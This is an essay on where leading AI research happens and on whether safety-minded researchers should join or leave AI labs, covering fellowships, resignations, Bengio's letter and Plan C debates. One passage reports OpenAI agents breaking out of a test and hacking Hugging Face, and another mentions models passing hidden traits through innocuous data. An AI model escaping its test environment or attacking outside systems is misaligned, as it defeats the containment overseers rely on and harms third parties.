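Google DeepMind in London is the best evidence that labs outside the San Francisco area can do leading AI research. Its researchers built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

Google, a Californian company, has owned DeepMind since 2014 and paid for its computers and long projects. DeepMind's AlphaFold therefore shows that researchers don't need to live in the Bay Area, but not that a lab can do without the money and chips that companies there control. The main AlphaFold paper lists 29 authors, and 13 of them have since left DeepMind, including Jumper, who went to Anthropic in San Francisco.

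Giroud and colleagues help explain how a distant office can keep up. About 81% of American inventors work for companies that also have inventors in other technology clusters. An inventor in Boston becomes more productive when other companies add inventors in Silicon Valley, if the Boston inventor's own company has inventors there too. Giroud and colleagues compare the company's Silicon Valley inventors to antennas, which pick up ideas and pass them on to colleagues.

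The effect was about as strong over long distances as short ones, but a company that had only a factory or sales office in the cluster gained nothing. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the strength of a company's connections raised patents per inventor by 8.2%. The study covers only the United States and builds on Moretti's methods, but uses its own test for cause and effect. If the same holds for AI labs, labs in London and San Francisco would each gain from having researchers in the other city.

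The Chinese labs are a harder test, because they don't belong to Californian companies and mostly hire from a separate pool of people. Most of DeepSeek's researchers, for example, trained in China. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

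Three months is a short gap for labs working under American limits on advanced chip sales, and some of it probably comes from those limits rather than from distance. But American companies accuse some Chinese labs of distillation, which means training on the answers of American models. If that accounts for much of their progress, those labs depend on the Bay Area more than the makeup of their staff suggests. Chinese labs have also developed their own methods, such as DeepSeek's way of reducing the memory a model needs to generate text, which others have adopted.

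Beijing and Hangzhou are also large clusters, with strong universities and rival companies close by. China's success is therefore evidence that a leading lab doesn't need to be in the Bay Area, but not that it could do equally well in a town with no other AI employers.

For a researcher such as Meera, who took a job in a San Francisco lab's London office, the quality of the team there probably matters more than the distance from California. But she has fewer labs to move to than she would in San Francisco, which weakens her position when she asks for a raise, and a British court might enforce a non-compete that a Californian court would throw out.

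## Should people worried about AI risk work inside the labs?

Some of the people who could most easily get a job at an AI lab think the labs are putting everyone in danger. Of the students who left university out of fear of AI, a few chose small non-profits and others went to OpenAI. Experienced researchers also have to choose whether to work inside or outside the labs on AI safety, which is research on how to keep AI systems under human control and stop them from causing serious harm.

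### Programmes for people entering AI safety

Many people now enter the field through a short, paid research programme. Most of these programmes require neither a doctorate nor earlier papers on machine learning, as Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, found when compiling a list of them. Three of them differ mainly in how senior their participants are:

| Programme | Who it is for | Length | Place | Pay per week |
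|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Anyone aged 18 or over | 12 weeks, often extended by 6 to 12 months | Berkeley or London | $1,600, plus housing |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | People moving into safety research | Four months | Mostly Berkeley | $3,850 |
| Anthropic Residency | Professors, technical founders and senior engineers | Six weeks to six months | San Francisco preferred | About $6,700 to $9,600 |

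MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a fellowship run by a non-profit. Each fellow works on a project with a mentor from a lab or an independent group such as Redwood Research, and meets them for at least an hour a week. People of all backgrounds can apply, and they need no experience of AI safety, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS arranges J-1 visas, which are for exchange visitors, for foreigners who come to Berkeley, but it doesn't arrange visas for London. Depending on their country and field, some J-1 holders must spend two years at home before they can get an H-1B or a green card, so anyone hoping to go on to an American lab should first check whether this rule applies to them.

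About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026, or 18 for each place, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis meant to improve the programme's selection. For the track that runs experiments on models, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS cut the research part by 40% if the applicant's experience was far from the mentor's subject. If a machine learning student and a physicist both earned 80 out of 100 on everything, the student would keep a score of 80 and the physicist's would fall to 64. MATS doesn't require a degree, but it gives a lot of weight to research experience, which most people get at university.

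MATS has 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. About 10% have founded safety startups, though some of them may also be counted in the 75%. An earlier announcement, when MATS had 446 alumni, put the share working in safety at about 80%. Neither figure separates people on OpenAI's safety team from people at a non-profit that monitors OpenAI, which is the difference that matters most in this dispute.

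The programme's survey of 123 alumni doesn't settle the question either. Depending on the intake, 83–100% of respondents work at an AI safety organisation and 50–100% work at a leading lab. The two groups must overlap heavily, unless a column is mislabelled. Successful alumni were also more likely to respond.

Anthropic's fellowship is a more direct way into a lab. Over 40% of the first group later joined Anthropic full-time, and over 80% produced papers. But the company planned for only 10 to 15 people when it launched the programme in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, so as few as five fellows may have been hired. Later groups are larger, and their hiring rate could be quite different.

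The residency, which Anthropic opened to applications in autumn 2026, is for people like the professors who already move to companies. Applicants don't need to know machine learning. Anthropic reasons that judging which questions are worth asking matters more as models improve, and that senior people in other quantitative fields already do this well. It wants residents to go on to full-time AI research, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Most of Anthropic's full-time research jobs require a move to San Francisco.

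Some programmes lead to work outside the labs. The fellows in the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) work on policy questions, such as how the government should evaluate AI models before using them.

### The case for joining

Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old professor at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026, partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture. About a week later, news broke that he was leaving to join OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he called AI safety the most important issue of our time, and mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) describes his new job as being on the safety team. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published on the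 day of the prize, reported that he was also worried about mathematics itself.

Tsimerman could have studied AI safety in Toronto. OpenAI's main advantage is that it can give him access to its unreleased models, the computers to experiment on them, and records of what the models have done. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing (Thompson, 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*). Outsiders can study such messages only if the company shares them.

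For other kinds of research, access to models is a weaker reason to join a lab than it used to be. University researchers can now download and examine the internals of models nearly as capable as the best ones labs sell. But outsiders still can't study the models labs haven't released, which are likely to cause trouble first.

A second argument is about who will be present when a lab makes its most dangerous decisions. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes two plans. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, ideally lasting decades. Plan C applies if governments fail to agree on a pause. The companies that take the danger seriously would stop just short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and spend whatever lead they had on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They would have very advanced AI to help them, but perhaps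 only two or six months to do this work.

Alexander accepts that Plan A is better and that Plan C is dangerous. But Plan C needs careful companies in the lead, with good alignment teams inside them. Alexander objects to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that worried companies should halt and worried employees should quit whatever their rivals do. Alexander argues that this would give up Plan C while making Plan A little or no more likely.

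Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a pause, which would prevent a disaster, and a 30% chance that Plan C works if there is no pause. The overall chance of success is 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%. If a mass resignation of safety staff raised the chance of a pause by five points and lowered Plan C's chance by five, the total would fall slightly, to 43.75%. But if the chance of a pause were already 60%, the same resignations would raise the total from 72% to 73.75%. People who think a pause is likely therefore have more reason to leave than people who think it is unlikely, even if they agree about everything else.

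### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who studied mathematics and has no doctorate, quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, which said both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

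He told Axios (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. That would have happened in early November, just before Anthropic went public. The timing rules out the suspicion that he was talking up the company's technology for money, though it doesn't make his argument right.

Coxon had joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety, and according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he still told the Wall Street Journal that its safety work was sincere. He complained that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. If that is true, replacing its staff with more careful people would help only a little.

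Two senior colleagues who stayed answered him in public, and neither disputed the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Hubinger's admission supports both sides, because the lack of a solution means the safety team needs more good people but also gives the company a strong reason to stop.

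Forlini's (2026) complaint in Fortune that Coxon had not said what anyone should do is a little unfair. Coxon's statement proposes agreements between American labs to limit their pace and raises the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable. It offers less on how to bring in other countries, which is where Alexander expects such plans to fail.

### Bengio's letter

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, went further on 8 October. In an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work, he asked people who put safety first to leave the labs (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He granted that there were real reasons to stay, above all the labs' information and resources. But he thought their safety teams were not slowing the race enough,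 partly because safety work can conflict with preparing the next model for sale.

Bengio's most personal argument is about self-deception. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he worries that lab researchers are doing the same. Coxon had described something similar to TIME, a mood close to resignation in which people decide that the race will happen anyway and try to make their own part as safe as they can. Staff paid in shares have an obvious motive to find this convincing. But motivated reasoning can also lead people to leave a lab, since quitting publicly brings attention and approval.

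Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that many of the leaders he had spoken to shared his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to be at the front to do any good. He rejects this argument, along with the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, because he thinks no company or country is ready to build it safely. In September he addressed the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei, and found their speeches very similar to his own. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he accuses the companies of admitting catastrophic risks without offering convincing technical solutions.

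Bengio is also recruiting lab researchers. He tells them they are needed at groups like LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Like Alexander, he doubts that governments will regulate the labs in time, but Alexander wants good people inside the leading companies when time runs out, while Bengio wants them outside, building a different kind of AI. Bengio's approach helps only if LawZero succeeds before the labs do something irreversible, or if its methods are good enough that the labs adopt them.

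Vitalik Buterin, a Thiel fellow who helped to found Ethereum, attacks Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that its supporters sound thoughtful but in practice agree with the people who simply want America to win. Both groups, he says, believe that they are the good guys and should therefore build powerful AI first. He also thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have drifted from wanting a large coalition to trusting a small one, a version of the groupthink that critics of clustering worry about. He says he has only medium confidence in these views.

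The two groups differ because Plan C requires the leaders to stop near the end and use up their advantage, and everyone outside has to trust them to do it. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who would bear the cost of such a pause while competitors caught up.

### Different jobs, different answers

Coxon worked on making models more capable. Someone in that job who thinks the race is reckless has a good reason to leave, since doing the job well speeds up the thing they fear. They may be right that another applicant would do the same work anyway, but then they can't also claim to be making much difference by staying.

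The same logic applies to safety staff. With 18 applicants for each place at MATS, beginners are fairly easy to replace, while an experienced researcher makes more difference by joining or leaving. A replacement may also care less about safety, which adds up if hundreds of worried people leave and only untroubled people apply. Tsimerman's case is hard to judge because a lab can't easily find another mathematician like him, but nobody yet knows how much good a number theorist can do in AI safety.

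Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, two weeks before publishing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton agrees with Coxon about the danger and says that many former colleagues feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He instead joined METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the labs' systems.

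### Who would check the labs

Benton's case for joining a lab starts from the risk that one could lose control of its systems, or start improving them very quickly, without the public ever knowing. He doesn't expect politicians to restrain the labs while such things can stay hidden. He wants companies to report accidents and near misses, publish how fast their models are improving, and let outsiders check that they follow their own safety rules. Those outsiders need to understand the systems nearly as well as the people who build them, and most people with that knowledge work at a lab.

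Outside bodies, including universities, can't pay what labs pay. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, a large sum for a non-profit. At $340,000 a year, the bottom of the salary range in one Anthropic job advert, that would pay about 120 researchers for five years and leave nothing for computers.

Visa rules favour working outside the labs, at least slightly, because non-profit research organisations don't have to enter the H-1B lottery. But a foreigner on an H-1B who wants to protest as Coxon did would be wise to find a new sponsor first.

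Labs and outside evaluators also depend on each other. Many MATS mentors work at labs, and an evaluator can test an unreleased model only with the company's cooperation. People who leave a lab for an evaluator know what to ask for, so a steady flow of staff from labs to evaluators may do more good than everyone choosing the same side. Those who move should at least sell their lab shares, since an evaluator who owns part of a lab can lose money by finding fault with it.

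### Do insiders change what labs do?

Staff as a group have power, but at OpenAI they used it to bring back their chief executive, not to make the company more cautious. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days.

Safety staff at the same company have a weaker record. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. He then joined Anthropic, another AI lab.

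Both departing and protesting employees have won some changes. In May 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, helped expose OpenAI's requirement that departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. He had refused to sign, and the company released former staff from the promise. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025.

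Coxon's resignation drew more than 150 million views in two days, and Thompson counts dozens of politicians who called for new safety rules. That is far more attention than most safety papers get. But attention is only the first step toward new rules, and it would be hard to credit any new law to one resignation, because Benton and Bengio raised similar complaints within weeks and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people.

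It is easier to find examples of useful research by insiders. Anthropic's fellows helped to produce Petri, a free tool for auditing AI models, and showed that one model can pass hidden traits to another through data that looks harmless. Much of this work is public, so outsiders benefit too. But these examples provide little evidence about whether a lab has ever delayed a product because of a discovery by insiders.

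Public evidence probably understates how much safety staff influence labs from the inside, because someone may resign and speak publicly when a safety team loses an argument, while a win usually leads to a launch that is a month late for reasons the company never explains. OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 in September 2026. Transformer, the newsletter that published Bengio's letter, called this a good decision but said OpenAI shouldn't have been making it alone. Internal records showing that safety staff had talked managers out of releasing the model would be strong evidence for joining a lab.

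Labs could publish, or show to an evaluator, a record of each objection that safety staff made to a launch, what managers decided, and what happened afterwards. They could also report what share of their computing power goes to safety research each year. A share that rose as the safety team grew would be encouraging, and a falling share would support Bengio's advice. If many safety staff do follow it, researchers could compare the labs that lost the most people with the others, though the most reckless labs would probably lose the most people, which would skew the comparison.

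MATS could best test its programme by comparing the applicants who just got in with those who just missed, as economists did with accepted and rejected conference papers. This would show whether the fellowship leads people into safety work or mainly picks people who were going there already. MATS has scores for the roughly 600 of its 2,200 applicants who reached the last round in summer 2026. If it also recorded which employer each of them joined and whether the job was on a safety team, it could see how many of its fellows end up making the labs' models more powerful.
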